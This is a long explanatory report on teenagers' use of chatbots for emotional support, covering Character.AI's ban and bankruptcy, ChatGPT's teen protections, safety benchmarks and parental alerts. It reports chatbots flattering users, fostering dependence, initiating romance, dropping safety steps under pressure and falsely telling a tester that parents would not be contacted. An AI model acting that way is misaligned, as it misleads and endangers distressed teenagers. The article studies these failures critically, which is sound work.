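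Faverio and Sidoti found that 14% of teenagers in households earning less than $75,000 use Character.AI, twice the 7% in households earning more. The difference is well outside sampling error. ChatGPT use has the opposite pattern, at 52% in the lower-income households and 62% in the higher-income ones. Character.AI use also differs by race, with 16% of Black, 10% of Hispanic and 6% of White teenagers using it. As with the parents' answers, the racial difference may partly account for the income difference. Faverio and Sidoti do not explain either one.

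### Why most emotional support probably comes from general assistants

McClain and colleagues do not report which chatbots teenagers use for emotional support or advice. However, 12% of teenagers had sought such support or advice from chatbots and only 9% use Character.AI, so at least a quarter of those who had sought it do not use Character.AI.

The real proportion is probably much higher. If Character.AI's users were three times as likely as the average chatbot user to have sought support, 54% of them would have done so. Those who did would still make up only about 40% of the 12% of teenagers who sought support, and some of them would have got it from another chatbot.

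Among chatbot users, 18% have sought emotional support or advice and only 8% do not use ChatGPT, so more than half of those who sought support must be ChatGPT users. They may have sought it from a different chatbot, since a teenager can use one for homework and another for personal problems. But someone who already has ChatGPT open for chemistry has little need to install a second app when she is upset. Arjun Sharda, the 15-year-old who wanted reassurance about a chemistry test, asked ChatGPT.

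### How a role-playing chatbot works

Anyone can create a character on Character.AI. In *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026) explain that the creator writes a name, a description, a longer definition and a greeting. These become instructions to the company's language model, which plays every character on the service, more than 10 million in all.

When a user types a message, the software gives the model the character's description and the conversation so far. The model predicts what would plausibly come next, which is usually something the character would say. The software adds this reply to the conversation and repeats the process when the user responds. If the description is of a grumpy neighbour, the same model writes grumpy replies. Users can also write a persona for themselves, and many put dialogue in quotation marks and actions in italics.

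The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so characters forget the early events of a long story. Young users complained to Character.AI about this, and about characters that contradict their own descriptions, such as one in a wheelchair who keeps walking. One user worked around the limit by having their character keep a journal, which put the important facts back into the conversation.

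Several features encourage people to keep talking. The story has no fixed ending, and a bored user can switch to another character at once. According to Blake and colleagues, the company has sent users emails from characters they have not yet met. Common Sense Media's assessment *Character.AI* reports that companions of this kind use personal pronouns, describe feelings, and can keep up a "relationship" over many conversations. The company has said that users spend an average of 75 minutes a day on the site, while one of its founders put it at about two hours. Neither figure is specific to teenagers.

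Many young users also complain that characters turn romantic unprompted. Some described a sibling or foster father character making advances to the underage character they were playing. Blake and colleagues suggest that the model tends towards romance and stops following what the creator wrote. Another possible reason, according to the Times, is that software designed to retain users will flirt more if most users respond well to flirting. A spokesperson told the Times that the company trains its models to respond to context and "minimise out-of-character responses".

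### The teenagers the Times followed

The Times reporter joined Discord communities for chatbot apps, said she was a journalist, and spent a year talking to teenagers who used the apps regularly. Her story centres on three friends. Quentin, a 15-year-old in Pennsylvania, started at 13 after seeing YouTube advertisements for an app called Talkie. He chatted for about an hour after school and up to five hours at a stretch on weekends. Much of the role-play was slapstick violence, such as running characters over with a lawn mower, but he also used the apps when he felt down, including after a close friend betrayed his trust.

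When her boyfriend broke up with her, Quentin's schoolfriend Sophia turned to chatbots playing fictional characters she had crushes on. She asked whether she and her ex would get back together, and they told her that he would come back, though no chatbot had any basis for predicting that. She called the exchange "a little bit of both advice and support", which matches Pew's answer option almost word for word.

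Langdon, Quentin's best friend, once talked to characters for 14 hours straight and felt unable to stop. He quit only because his tablet broke, and when he got another one months later, the urge had mostly gone. Quentin's use fell after he and Sophia started dating. He regretted spending hundreds of hours on the chats but thought they had improved his writing and perhaps made it easier to talk about his feelings. When the reporter asked about "dating bots", most of the teenagers laughed, and Quentin called it a game.

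The story covers a few regular users who agreed to talk to a reporter, and some of them are friends, so their habits may not be typical. It is useful because it follows them over time. If Langdon had answered a survey on the day of his 14-hour session and again a year later, he would have reported very different behaviour.

### Accounts of dependence

Researchers at Drexel University looked for teenagers who had trouble quitting Character.AI. For *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (Namvarpour, Brofsky and colleagues, 2025), they searched a Reddit forum about the platform for posts from January 2023 to April 2025 containing words such as "obsess", "unhealthy" and "quit". They used a language model to pick out posts that seemed to be by people aged 13 to 17, then checked the results by hand. This left 318 posts from 291 accounts.

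They compared the posts with six signs that psychologists use to describe behavioural addiction:

- **Salience:** the activity dominates a person's thoughts.
- **Mood modification:** the person uses it to feel better.
- **Tolerance:** it takes more and more time.
- **Withdrawal:** stopping is distressing.
- **Conflict:** it clashes with other parts of life, or with the person's own wish to stop.
- **Relapse:** the person quits and then returns.

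All six appeared in the posts. Teenagers were frustrated with their own use in 60 posts (19%) and described being attached to a character in 43. In 15, they had quit and gone back. One teenager had spent 89 hours on the site in a week, and another had skipped classes to use it. Teenagers who explained why they had started mentioned coping, loneliness or mental health more often than creativity or boredom.

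The 19% is a percentage of posts that the researchers had selected for words about dependence, so it does not measure how many of Character.AI's users are dependent. The search terms probably also favoured posts that gave emotional rather than creative reasons for starting. Namvarpour and colleagues acknowledge that people who recognise a problem and choose to write about it may be overrepresented, and they could not verify anyone's age.

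Their results are more useful for showing how teenagers stop. Teenagers most often said they had gradually realised that the habit was harming them. In 18 posts, they stopped because of new friendships, a relationship or other priorities, as Quentin did. In another 17, they left because stricter filters had made the characters dull. Restrictions can therefore reduce use, although some other teenagers grieved when an update removed a character they were attached to.

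A larger study by the same group, *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026), covers more products. The researchers extracted 17,053 quotations from 3,930 posts in Reddit communities about AI chatbots. They found both comfort and dependence, and some users felt guilt or grief over a chatbot while knowing that it was artificial. The researchers attribute the attachment to the way the program responds to what the user has just said, appears to remember their past, and seems to be someone in particular. Reminding users that they are talking to a machine does not change any of these qualities.

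This study has the same weakness as the first. The instructions for extracting quotations prioritised dependence and distress, and a language model inferred the writers' ages. In a test on 1,000 posts, the model's "teenager" labels were correct about 95% of the time, but it missed about a quarter of the posts teenagers wrote.

When Drexel University (2026) publicised the first study, it cited an estimate that more than half of US teenagers regularly use companion chatbots "such as Character.AI, Replika and Kindroid". This estimate is hard to reconcile with Pew's figure of 9% for Character.AI. It probably comes from Common Sense Media's 2025 survey, which counted ChatGPT as a companion if teenagers used it like one.

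### Comfort, experiment and identity

Blake and colleagues at the University of Sydney viewed the same product much more favourably. They spent eight months observing Character.AI's official Discord server, which has more than 500,000 members, and analysed 4,172 posts in which users introduced themselves. Half of these users, and about three-quarters of those who gave an age, said they were 13 to 17. A third gave no age. Among users under 18, 59% had created at least one character.

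The researchers identified three aims in young people's use:

- **Restoration** is seeking comfort or relief. Users created "comfort bots" for exam nerves, break-ups and period pain, often based on a favourite character such as Percy Jackson.
- **Exploration** covers storytelling and testing limits. One teenager developed a plot that grew to the length of three books, while others enjoyed provoking characters or staging crimes.
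- **Transformation** is working through experiences or trying out an identity. A 14-year-old created a group of "fake friends" who exclude the user, and others made copies of themselves.

Only restoration clearly matches Pew's "emotional support or advice". Someone acting out a painful friendship might classify it as fun, casual conversation, or none of Pew's eight uses. Pew's 12% could therefore leave out some emotionally serious role-play.

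The evidence for the three aims is thinner than the number of users suggests. The 4,172 introductions supplied ages, genders and favourite characters, but the aims come mainly from 148 other posts by young people. The Week's *How do teens really use AI companions* (2026), an article by the same researchers for a general audience, refers to 2,236 posts by 13- to 17-year-olds, which equals the 148 posts plus the 2,088 introductions from users of that age.

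The setting also favours positive accounts, because these were enthusiasts posting under usernames on the company's own server, many of them to request features. Blake and colleagues found little discussion of romantic characters and say that stigma may have kept people from mentioning them. They did not see any of the conversations with the chatbots, and they cannot say whether comfort from a character helps a teenager recover or delays proper help.

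The Drexel study looked for users in trouble and the Sydney study for the keenest users, so they disagree less than they seem to. Langdon would fit in both, because he spent 14 hours unable to stop and later used characters to get ideas for his stories. Neither study can show which experience is more common among the 9%.

### The ban on open-ended chat

On 29 October 2025, less than three weeks after Pew finished its survey, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended chats. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would first limit these chats to two hours a day, then reduce that limit before ending them by 25 November. Several families had already sued the company, but its announcement did not mention the lawsuits, as Futurism's *Scratch That* pointed out. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators about how open-ended chat might affect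 teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly".

SiliconANGLE (2025) expected Character.AI to lose about 10% of its 20 million users. Its chief executive, Karandeep Anand, said that fewer than 10% of users had given an age under 18, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*. These figures imply at most 2 million minors worldwide in a month, while Pew's 9% implies about 1.9 million teenage users in the United States alone. Unless nearly all of Character.AI's underage users were American, many of the teenagers in Pew's figure must have used the service less than once a month or lied about their age.

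The main replacement is Stories, which TechRadar's *Character.ai launches Stories to keep teens engaged* describes as visual fiction in which the user chooses how the characters and plot develop. In a blog post quoted by Dataconomy, the company called it "a guided way to create and explore fiction". Teenagers can still follow a character through an adventure, but Stories is a poor substitute for a comfort bot because they can no longer type whatever is on their mind and get an answer.

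The Sydney researchers oppose the ban, arguing that it ended creative and expressive uses along with harmful ones and that companies should build better products for teenagers. Namvarpour and colleagues worry that suddenly losing a character can distress the most attached users. They would prefer tools that help users leave when they choose. Some Character.AI users had favoured an age limit themselves. In March 2025, about 4,000 people on its Discord server voted on the minimum age for unsupervised use, and 57% chose 17, the highest option.

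### How the company checks ages

Character.AI used to rely on the date of birth that users typed in, which is easy to fake, as Hwb, the Welsh government's education website, notes. With the ban, the company introduced a model that estimates age partly from the kinds of characters a person talks to, according to The Verge's report *Character.AI is banning minors from AI character chats*. An adult whom the model classes as a minor can appeal with a selfie. If that fails, a separate company called Persona asks for an identity document, which Character.AI says it never sees (PiunikaWeb, 2025).

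The age checks started gradually and only in the United States. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported that commentators were already questioning them the day after the announcement. Quentin and his friends, all under 18, could still use the chats after the ban. Deniz Demir, the company's head of safety engineering, told the Times that the model concentrates on active accounts, so it is less likely to identify a minor who logs in rarely.

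The age-detection model has much more data on a teenager who chats for hours a day than on one who visits once a month, so it should be more likely to miss the occasional user, which is arguably the better error to make. But a heavy user who opens a new account with a false birth date presumably starts with no history for the model to analyse. The company has not published how many minors the checks miss or how many adults they wrongly block.

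### Where the teenagers went

No survey has yet tracked what teenagers did after losing access. The Times reported that some were distraught. Quentin's friends hardly used the service by then, and Langdon eventually gave up chatbots altogether, but the ban was not the reason in either case.

Some teenagers probably moved to other role-playing apps. Namvarpour and colleagues found six posts, all from before the ban, in which teenagers unhappy with changes to Character.AI had tried similar sites. These alternatives may be worse, since teenagers told the Times they saw the most disturbing sexual content on PolyBuzz and Janitor AI, both of which officially require users to be over 18. Others may have turned to ChatGPT, which most of them probably already had. OpenAI introduced extra protections for teenagers on ChatGPT in August 2026, according to ABC11's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens'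 experience amid scrutiny over child safety* (2026).

Pew's 9% figure describes teenagers' use of Character.AI just before it closed its chats to minors, and there is no comparable figure for late 2026. If Pew repeated the question, the answers would be harder to interpret because a teenager who only uses Stories could truthfully say yes.

### Bankruptcy and the chat histories

Character.AI's parent company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, which allows it to keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that the filing would not have surprised anyone who had followed the company for a while.

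Two days after the filing, a group of state attorneys general told the Delaware court that any sale must deal with child safety, age checks and privacy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) explains that their notice reserved the right to object formally but was not itself a formal objection. It cited more than 20 million monthly users, about the same as before the ban. That could mean few people left, or that the number was out of date.

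According to Brinsa's *Kids' Chatbot Secrets Now Have a Starting Bid*, a bidder offered $10 million in November for assets including the app and the record of what its users had typed. The deal depends on transferring those records without asking users for permission again. The records presumably include conversations teenagers had before the ban, some about things they had told nobody else.

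## How chatbots respond to a distressed teenager

Most teenagers who turn to a chatbot for emotional support probably use a general assistant such as ChatGPT. Suppose a 15-year-old girl tells one at 11:30 p.m. that her best friend has stopped speaking to her and the rest of their group has taken the friend's side. She adds that nobody would notice if she weren't there any more.

The last remark could be an exaggeration or a warning sign. The company's software has to identify her as 15 and apply the right instructions, the model has to generate a sensible reply, and a separate check has to detect any sign of danger. She may then get a suggestion to call a crisis line or talk to an adult, her parents may get an alert, or nothing more may happen.

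### Establishing her age

If the girl gave her real age when she signed up, ChatGPT applies its protections for under-18s automatically. For users who did not, OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced a model that estimates whether an account belongs to a minor, using signals such as how old the account is, when its owner is active and what they talk about. OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* adds that the company will use the under-18 settings whenever it is unsure of a user's age, and that adults will be able to remove those settings by verifying their age.

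Common Sense Media's research arm tested whether ChatGPT would move accounts to its teen settings when users wrote like young adolescents. It ran the tests between late August and late September 2026 for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens*. Testers registered several accounts as 19-year-olds, then sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days on subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT did not move any of the accounts to the teen settings, even when a tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT repeated the age in its reply.

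Seven days may be too short for a model that relies partly on a user's habits to estimate age. But a girl who signed up as a 19-year-old could evidently go a week or more without the teen protections, and a parent who saw ChatGPT mention her age might assume they were on.

### Instructions she does not see

A company can put standing instructions, called a system prompt, in front of everything a user types, just as Character.AI's software gives the model a character's description. This lets the same model answer a teenager and an adult differently. The model also learns rules in training. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the rules for under-18s forbid ChatGPT from talking romantically, fostering emotional dependence or giving the impression that it is conscious or has feelings.

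*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such instructions matter. Twelve clinicians helped design the test and wrote 106 scenarios, which the researchers expanded into 983 versions that differ, for example, in whether the teenager accepts an offer of help. A language model played the teenager, and the researchers ran 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges with 18 models. About half the conversations had no system prompt, and the rest had one that gave the user's age as 13 to 17 and set rules based on OpenAI's principles for under-18s.

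Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, then scored each conversation on whichever of 22 safety criteria applied.

| Criterion | Failures without the teen prompt (%) | Failures with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Does not encourage emotional dependence | 54 | 15 |
| Does not assist dangerous substance use | 56 | 22 |
| Does not form a romantic or sexual relationship | 26 | 5 |
| Recognises indirect signs of suicide risk | 52 | 52 |
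| All 22 criteria | 43.3 | 24.9 |

The prompt worked best against behaviour that it named. It did not improve responses to indirect signs of suicide risk, such as the girl's remark that nobody would notice. Even on emotional dependence, most of the improvement was from "fail" to "partly met", and only about 18% of results with the prompt were full passes.

A model failed a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of that scenario's roughly nine versions, so a 43% failure rate does not mean that a teenager has a 43% chance of a bad conversation. When Mock and colleagues compared individual versions in which the teenager accepted or declined help, the failure rates were 20% and 24% without the prompt and about 13% with it. The criterion on indirect suicide risk also has no "partly met" rating, so a partly adequate reply counts as a failure.

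The scoring is fairly reliable but not precise. On 30 test conversations, Claude matched the clinicians' majority judgment in 91% of decisions, but most of those decisions were about whether a criterion applied. On the 58 replies that both Claude and the majority rated, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. The clinicians also often disagreed with one another, for example about when asking about risk does more harm than good.

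### Why the reply may take her side

After a language model has learned to predict text, companies often tune it using people's choices between pairs of replies. A second model learns to predict which reply people will prefer, and the company adjusts the chatbot to write replies that this second model scores highly.

If people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, those replies get high ratings whether or not they give good advice, and chatbots become sycophantic without anyone intending it. A girl who has quarrelled with a friend would probably rather read that the friend is being cruel than answer a question about what happened before the quarrel. She can give the first reply a thumbs-up within seconds, but the data will never show whether it helped her mend the friendship.

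In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because the update made the model flatter users. The company later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

Users' ratings of chatbot replies are even less trustworthy when the users are distressed. In one of the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests, a tester played a teenager who had not slept for four days and was hearing voices. ChatGPT interrupted the conversation to ask which of two replies the tester preferred. A teenager in that state may well choose the reply that confirms what the voices tell her, and a model trained on such choices would learn to give more replies like it.

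In *SAFE-Teen*, the models failed more often when the simulated teenager pushed back. When the teenager responded to a refusal with emotional pressure, failures on mental health diagnosis rose by 11.8 percentage points without the teen prompt and 9.9 points with it, and failures on medication advice rose by 9.7 and 7.7 points. When the teenager turned down outside help, failures on emotional dependence rose by 17.6 points without the prompt but only 1.6 points with it.

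Some models write out their reasoning before they reply, which may help explain why this happens. Mock and colleagues found that, in 6% of cases across nine models, the reasoning identified a risk but included a decision to skip or postpone a step the criteria required, nearly always because the teenager had already refused it. A counsellor would return to the subject later if a 15-year-old had hinted at suicide, even though dropping a subject on request is usually considerate.

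### Detecting danger

While the model writes to the girl, a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, estimates how likely a message is to involve self-harm. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system acts, for example by switching to a different model. According to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025), OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to reasoning models in September 2025. These models work through a problem before replying and follow safety guidelines more consistently.

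OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* acknowledges that ChatGPT has sometimes failed to block content, usually because a classifier underestimated how serious it was.

The models are particularly weak at handling indirect language, but they seldom miss the words themselves. In the reasoning that Mock and colleagues examined, a detail that clinicians had flagged was missing for only 1% of opening messages. For 30%, the reasoning mentioned the detail but did not treat it as a safety concern. A model might note that the girl feels nobody would miss her and still treat the message as a question about friendship. Identifying the risk did not help much by itself. Replies failed in 66% of cases where the reasoning did not identify a risk, 58% where it identified one but did not plan everything the situation called for, and 14% where it identified one and planned every step.

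A separate problem is that ChatGPT may violate its safeguards after many messages, as OpenAI has acknowledged. One likely reason is that the standing instructions become a smaller share of the text the model works from, while its own earlier replies become a larger share. A model that has spent two hours agreeing with the girl about her friends will tend to keep agreeing.

Risk can also be hard to recognize when a teenager hints at suicidal thoughts in one chat and, in the next, asks a question that seems innocent on its own. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes on earlier warning signs that ChatGPT keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. OpenAI reported that its updates improved safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases by 50% within long conversations and by 39%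 across separate ones. These figures are hard to interpret without the starting rates, since a 50% improvement could be a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

OpenAI reported in October 2026 that teenagers use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day on average, and that fewer than 2% of them chat for over three hours without a break, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Those few may include some of the most distressed teenagers, but tests such as *SAFE-Teen* stop after 20 exchanges, so they do not show what happens in sessions that long.

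### ChatGPT's teen protections in practice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August 2026. It is a set of restrictions and features within ChatGPT, not a separate app or model. The company had already added parental controls in September 2025. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) also describes more frequent break reminders, added in July. The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after.

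| Protection | How it should work | What the testers found |
|---|---|---|
| Age estimate | Moves likely minors to the teen settings | No account registered to an adult moved within seven days |
| Limits on friend-like behaviour | No romance, claimed feelings or encouragement of dependence | Refused explicit romance, but still described its own likes and fears |
| Break reminders | Encourage teenagers to pause during long use | Two reminders in nearly 2,000 prompts |
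| Quiet hours | Parents choose when ChatGPT is unavailable | Worked until a tester changed the device's time zone |
| Alerts to parents | Warn of serious self-harm concerns or eating disorders | None on more than a dozen new accounts, four in weeks of other tests |

The testers also compared how ChatGPT answered the same mental health prompts before and after the launch. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had judged in advance that 201 of these prompts warranted a referral to a crisis line or other professional help.

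| The reply included | Before launch (%) | After launch (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33 | 23 |
| A specific kind of professional | 68 | 58 |
| Any hotline, professional or medical resource | 77 | 74 |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87 | 94 |

The drop from 77% to 74% is about six prompts and may be chance, since a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently on another day. The fall in hotline referrals is harder to attribute to chance. The share of ChatGPT's replies that named a hotline fell from 88% before the launch to 77% after it on suicide and self-harm, and from 63% to 3% on depression. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the teen settings are not necessarily responsible.

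The chatbot would very probably have suggested that the girl talk to an adult, which may be all she needs for a broken friendship. But it would probably not have asked her a question, and without asking, it could not tell whether she meant "nobody would notice" literally. Before the launch, nearly all replies to the 201 prompts contained at least one question, often to check whether the teenager was safe. Afterwards only 13% did. An earlier study of eating and weight advice, *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, similarly found that two chatbots gave formulaic lists of tips without asking for more information.

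The replies were about half as long as before but harder to read, at roughly a tenth-grade level instead of an eighth-grade level. But clinicians judged much of the content sound, and ChatGPT generally refused to give dangerous information. The institute's rating of "unacceptable risk" mostly reflects failures to recognise a crisis and involve other people.

### Google, Meta and other companies' models

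Google's Gemini and Meta AI are the next most popular chatbots among American teenagers. The Youth AI Safety Institute rates Gemini with its teen protections "high risk" and Meta AI "unacceptable risk". The institute takes money from industry, including some companies whose products it rates, but has sole control of its findings.

*SAFE-Teen* included the companies' models but not the teen settings in their apps. The percentages below combine Mock and colleagues' published counts for three risk areas.

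| Model | Failures without the teen prompt (%) | Failures with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (OpenAI) | 14 | 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 24 | 17 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 32 | 14 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 61 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (Google) | 61 | 44 |

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, on its highest reasoning setting, had the lowest rate with the teen prompt, at 7.5%. This is consistent with Meta AI's poor rating, because a teenager benefits from a well-behaved model only if the company runs it with suitable instructions and enough reasoning. The gap between OpenAI's and Google's models is far too large for small scoring errors to explain. Favouritism by the automated judge is not an obvious explanation either, since the judge was an Anthropic model and Anthropic's models did not come first.

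### Earlier tests and the models they used

The chatbots tested in 2025 have since changed. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a research review, describes a test from that year by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which a chatbot gave harmful content in 44% of its responses to a fictional 13-year-old struggling with self-harm. The review also cites work showing that chatbots had become much better at answering direct statements about suicide.

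Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025) similarly found that the chatbots had improved at responding to explicit mentions of suicide and self-harm but could not safely handle the full range of conditions, from ongoing anxiety and depression to acute crises. The organisation based its advice to parents on this assessment.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) reports the company's own tests from that period. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, an updated GPT-5 met OpenAI's standards 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. Clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so the 91% score depends partly on whose standards the company adopted.

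GPT-5.5 Instant was ChatGPT's default model by May 2026, so neither GPT-4o nor the GPT-5 versions in these tests show how ChatGPT behaves now. *SAFE-Teen*, from November 2026, tested models much closer to current products, but OpenAI and Meta have already released newer ones. Still, the problem with indirect language has lasted through several generations of models.

### When an alert reaches a parent

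OpenAI can alert a teenager's parents only if their account is linked to the teenager's, and the teenager can unlink it at any time. According to OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls*, a small team of trained people reviews the situation when software detects a possible risk of self-harm, and OpenAI contacts the parents if the team sees signs of acute distress. OpenAI may also tell parents if it bans their teenager's account for violent activity, but it says these alerts are "designed to be narrow" so that they do not apply to fiction, gaming or general anger.

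To find out what triggers an alert, the Youth AI Safety Institute's testers created more than a dozen new teen accounts and linked each to a parent's account. They played four fictional teenagers in explicit crises over suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, for between five minutes and an hour. These tests triggered no alerts, while the institute's other tests, which lasted weeks, triggered four. Of the two alerts sent before the August launch, one came three hours after the first crisis message and the other came three days after. The two sent after the launch came within an hour of testing on the topic, but neither included the time of the conversation that triggered it.

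The institute concluded that alerts depend on a history of worrying conversations, not on how serious any one message is. OpenAI disputed the test because accounts need to be linked for about three hours before alerts work, and a spokesperson argued that most of the tests may have finished before then, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news story based on Reuters reporting. The institute found that some accounts linked for longer still received no alerts, but it did not publish how many.

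Both explanations fit most of the results, because the accounts that produced alerts had been linked for weeks and also contained weeks of crisis conversations. Testers could separate the two by linking a new account, using it only for homework for a week, and then writing one explicit message. In the meantime, parents should link accounts well before they expect to need an alert, and should not assume that their teenager is fine because they haven't received one.

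A teenager may also be wrong about what her parents will learn. In one conversation on a linked account with alerts switched on, ChatGPT told the tester that it would not contact parents. ChatGPT may not send the alert itself, but OpenAI can, and a teenager who confided because of that assurance could reasonably feel betrayed.

### Why most automatic alerts would be wrong

Even a very accurate detector would raise mostly false alarms, because few users are in a suicidal crisis in any one week. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". This figure covers users of all ages and measures what they type rather than how many are suicidal. It includes only explicit signs, so the girl's remark would probably not count.

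Two terms are needed here. Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a detector catches, and specificity is the share of other users that it correctly leaves alone. Suppose that a detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. These values are assumptions, since OpenAI has not published its own. In a week with 100,000 users, the results would be:

| | Users with explicit signs | Other users | Total |
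|---|---|---|---|
| Detector raises an alert | 135 | 999 | 1,134 |
| Detector stays silent | 15 | 98,851 | 98,866 |
| Total | 150 | 99,850 | 100,000 |

Only 135 of the 1,134 alerts, or 12%, would be right. The general formula, in which prevalence is the share of users who really show the signs, is:

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

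The detector wrongly flags only 1% of the other users, but there are so many of them that false alarms outnumber real cases by more than seven to one. OpenAI makes the same point using a rare disease as an example, and accepts some false positives to find enough of the dangerous conversations.

An alert that is right 12% of the time is still informative, because a flagged user is about 80 times as likely as the average user to have shown explicit signs. That is enough to justify showing a crisis line, since a mistaken suggestion takes the user only a few seconds to read. Constant mistaken suggestions do have a drawback, because teenagers may stop reading them. ChatGPT gave a referral in response to 27 of 30 prompts about ADHD for which the institute's experts thought none was necessary.

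Telling parents is a much bigger step. If each teenager who showed no explicit signs had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm every week, about 41% of their families would get at least one in a year. The real share would be lower because the same teenagers, such as a girl who writes dark fiction, would set off the detector repeatedly. Parents who had received several false alarms might ignore a real one.

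Some false alarms would involve teenagers who were miserable or self-harming but not suicidal, and many parents would want to know. Even a correct alert could be dangerous for some teenagers. One of the institute's invented teenagers lived with an abusive father and was afraid of what he would do if he found out how she felt.

Companies can reduce false alarms in several ways, each with a cost:

- **A stricter detector.** With a specificity of 99.9% and the same sensitivity, about 57% of alerts would be right. But raising the threshold normally lowers sensitivity too, so more real cases would go unnoticed.
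- **Human review.** If reviewers kept 95% of the real cases and dismissed 95% of the false ones, about 72% of the remaining alerts would be right. For every 10 million teenagers using the service, they would have about 113,000 cases a week to read, quickly enough for an alert to be useful.
- **Waiting for more evidence.** Several worrying conversations are a better sign of danger than one. This would produce the pattern that the institute thinks it found, and it would miss a teenager who describes a crisis for the first time.

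The rate among teenagers may differ from 0.15%, and a higher rate would make alerts more accurate. At 1%, nearly half of the alerts from the detector in the example would be correct. Before its tests, the Youth AI Safety Institute published *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, which asked for basic facts about the alerts, including how many accounts are linked and how many alerts are late or missed. Parents would need those figures to judge how much an alert, or the lack of one, should worry them.

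### Services with people behind the chatbot

Common Sense Media tested two school services, Alongside and Sonar, that combine a chatbot with human oversight. In simulated crises, both had a trained person on the phone to the test account's guardian within 15 minutes. Its report, *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026), covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five apps designed for mental health care, on 13 conditions including anxiety, psychosis and suicidal thoughts.

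The apps that teenagers can download themselves did much worse. Common Sense Media rated Wysa, one of the most popular, an "unacceptable" risk because it failed to recognise psychiatric emergencies and had no human oversight. The other two, Earkick and Youper, disappeared from app stores during the tests without referring their users elsewhere. More than 3 million people had used them, and it is unclear what will happen to those users' mental health data.

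When a danger is rare and uncertain, a phone call works better than an automatic message because the caller can ask questions and correct a false alarm within minutes. Schools also know who their students are and whom to call. But the results come from test accounts and do not show how often the services alarm families unnecessarily or whether the calls help. Offering the same service to a chatbot's hundreds of millions of users would be much harder, and many teenagers confide in chatbots because no adult is listening.

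## What mental health experts fear and what studies show

Tests of chatbots' replies cannot show how those replies affect the teenagers who read them. Mental health experts fear several such effects, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

The day after Pew's report came out, Silberling (2026) wrote in TechCrunch's *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support* that teenagers were using AI in roles that friends or family would usually fill. Laura Erickson-Schroth, chief medical officer of the Jed Foundation, had already told the education news site K-12 Dive that AI companions offer emotional support "that isn't coming from a human being" and frequently misinform young people.

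UMass Chan Medical School warns that adolescents who are lonely, anxious or have trouble communicating may form strong attachments to chatbots and turn to them instead of people, which can distort what they expect of real relationships. It adds that wrong advice given confidently can reinforce unhealthy beliefs. The American Psychological Association worries most that a chatbot will take the place of a qualified professional.

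These warnings contain five claims: that chatbots isolate teenagers, make them emotionally dependent, displace friends or treatment, reinforce harmful beliefs and stunt social skills. One could be true without the others. For example, a girl might depend on a chatbot every night and still see her friends as often as before.

### The Jed Foundation's survey

Between October 2025 and April 2026, the Jed Foundation (2026) surveyed more than 5,500 middle and high school students in 21 American schools and school districts. It previewed the results for congressional staff in July. Nearly three in five students had used AI when they felt sad, stressed or lonely. Nearly a third had used it for advice on relationships or problems, and more than one in ten for companionship.

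Students who used AI in any of these ways, or for emotional or mental health support, were lonelier and more likely to have poor mental health, and they had a greater history of suicidal thoughts and behaviours. The foundation announced further results in October under the headline *New JED Research Shows Link Between Teens' AI Use, Suicidal Thoughts* (2026).

A link of this kind does not show that AI made anyone suicidal, because the suicidal thoughts may have started years before the AI use. For example, a 17-year-old in the survey who had such thoughts at 12 would have had them before ChatGPT existed.

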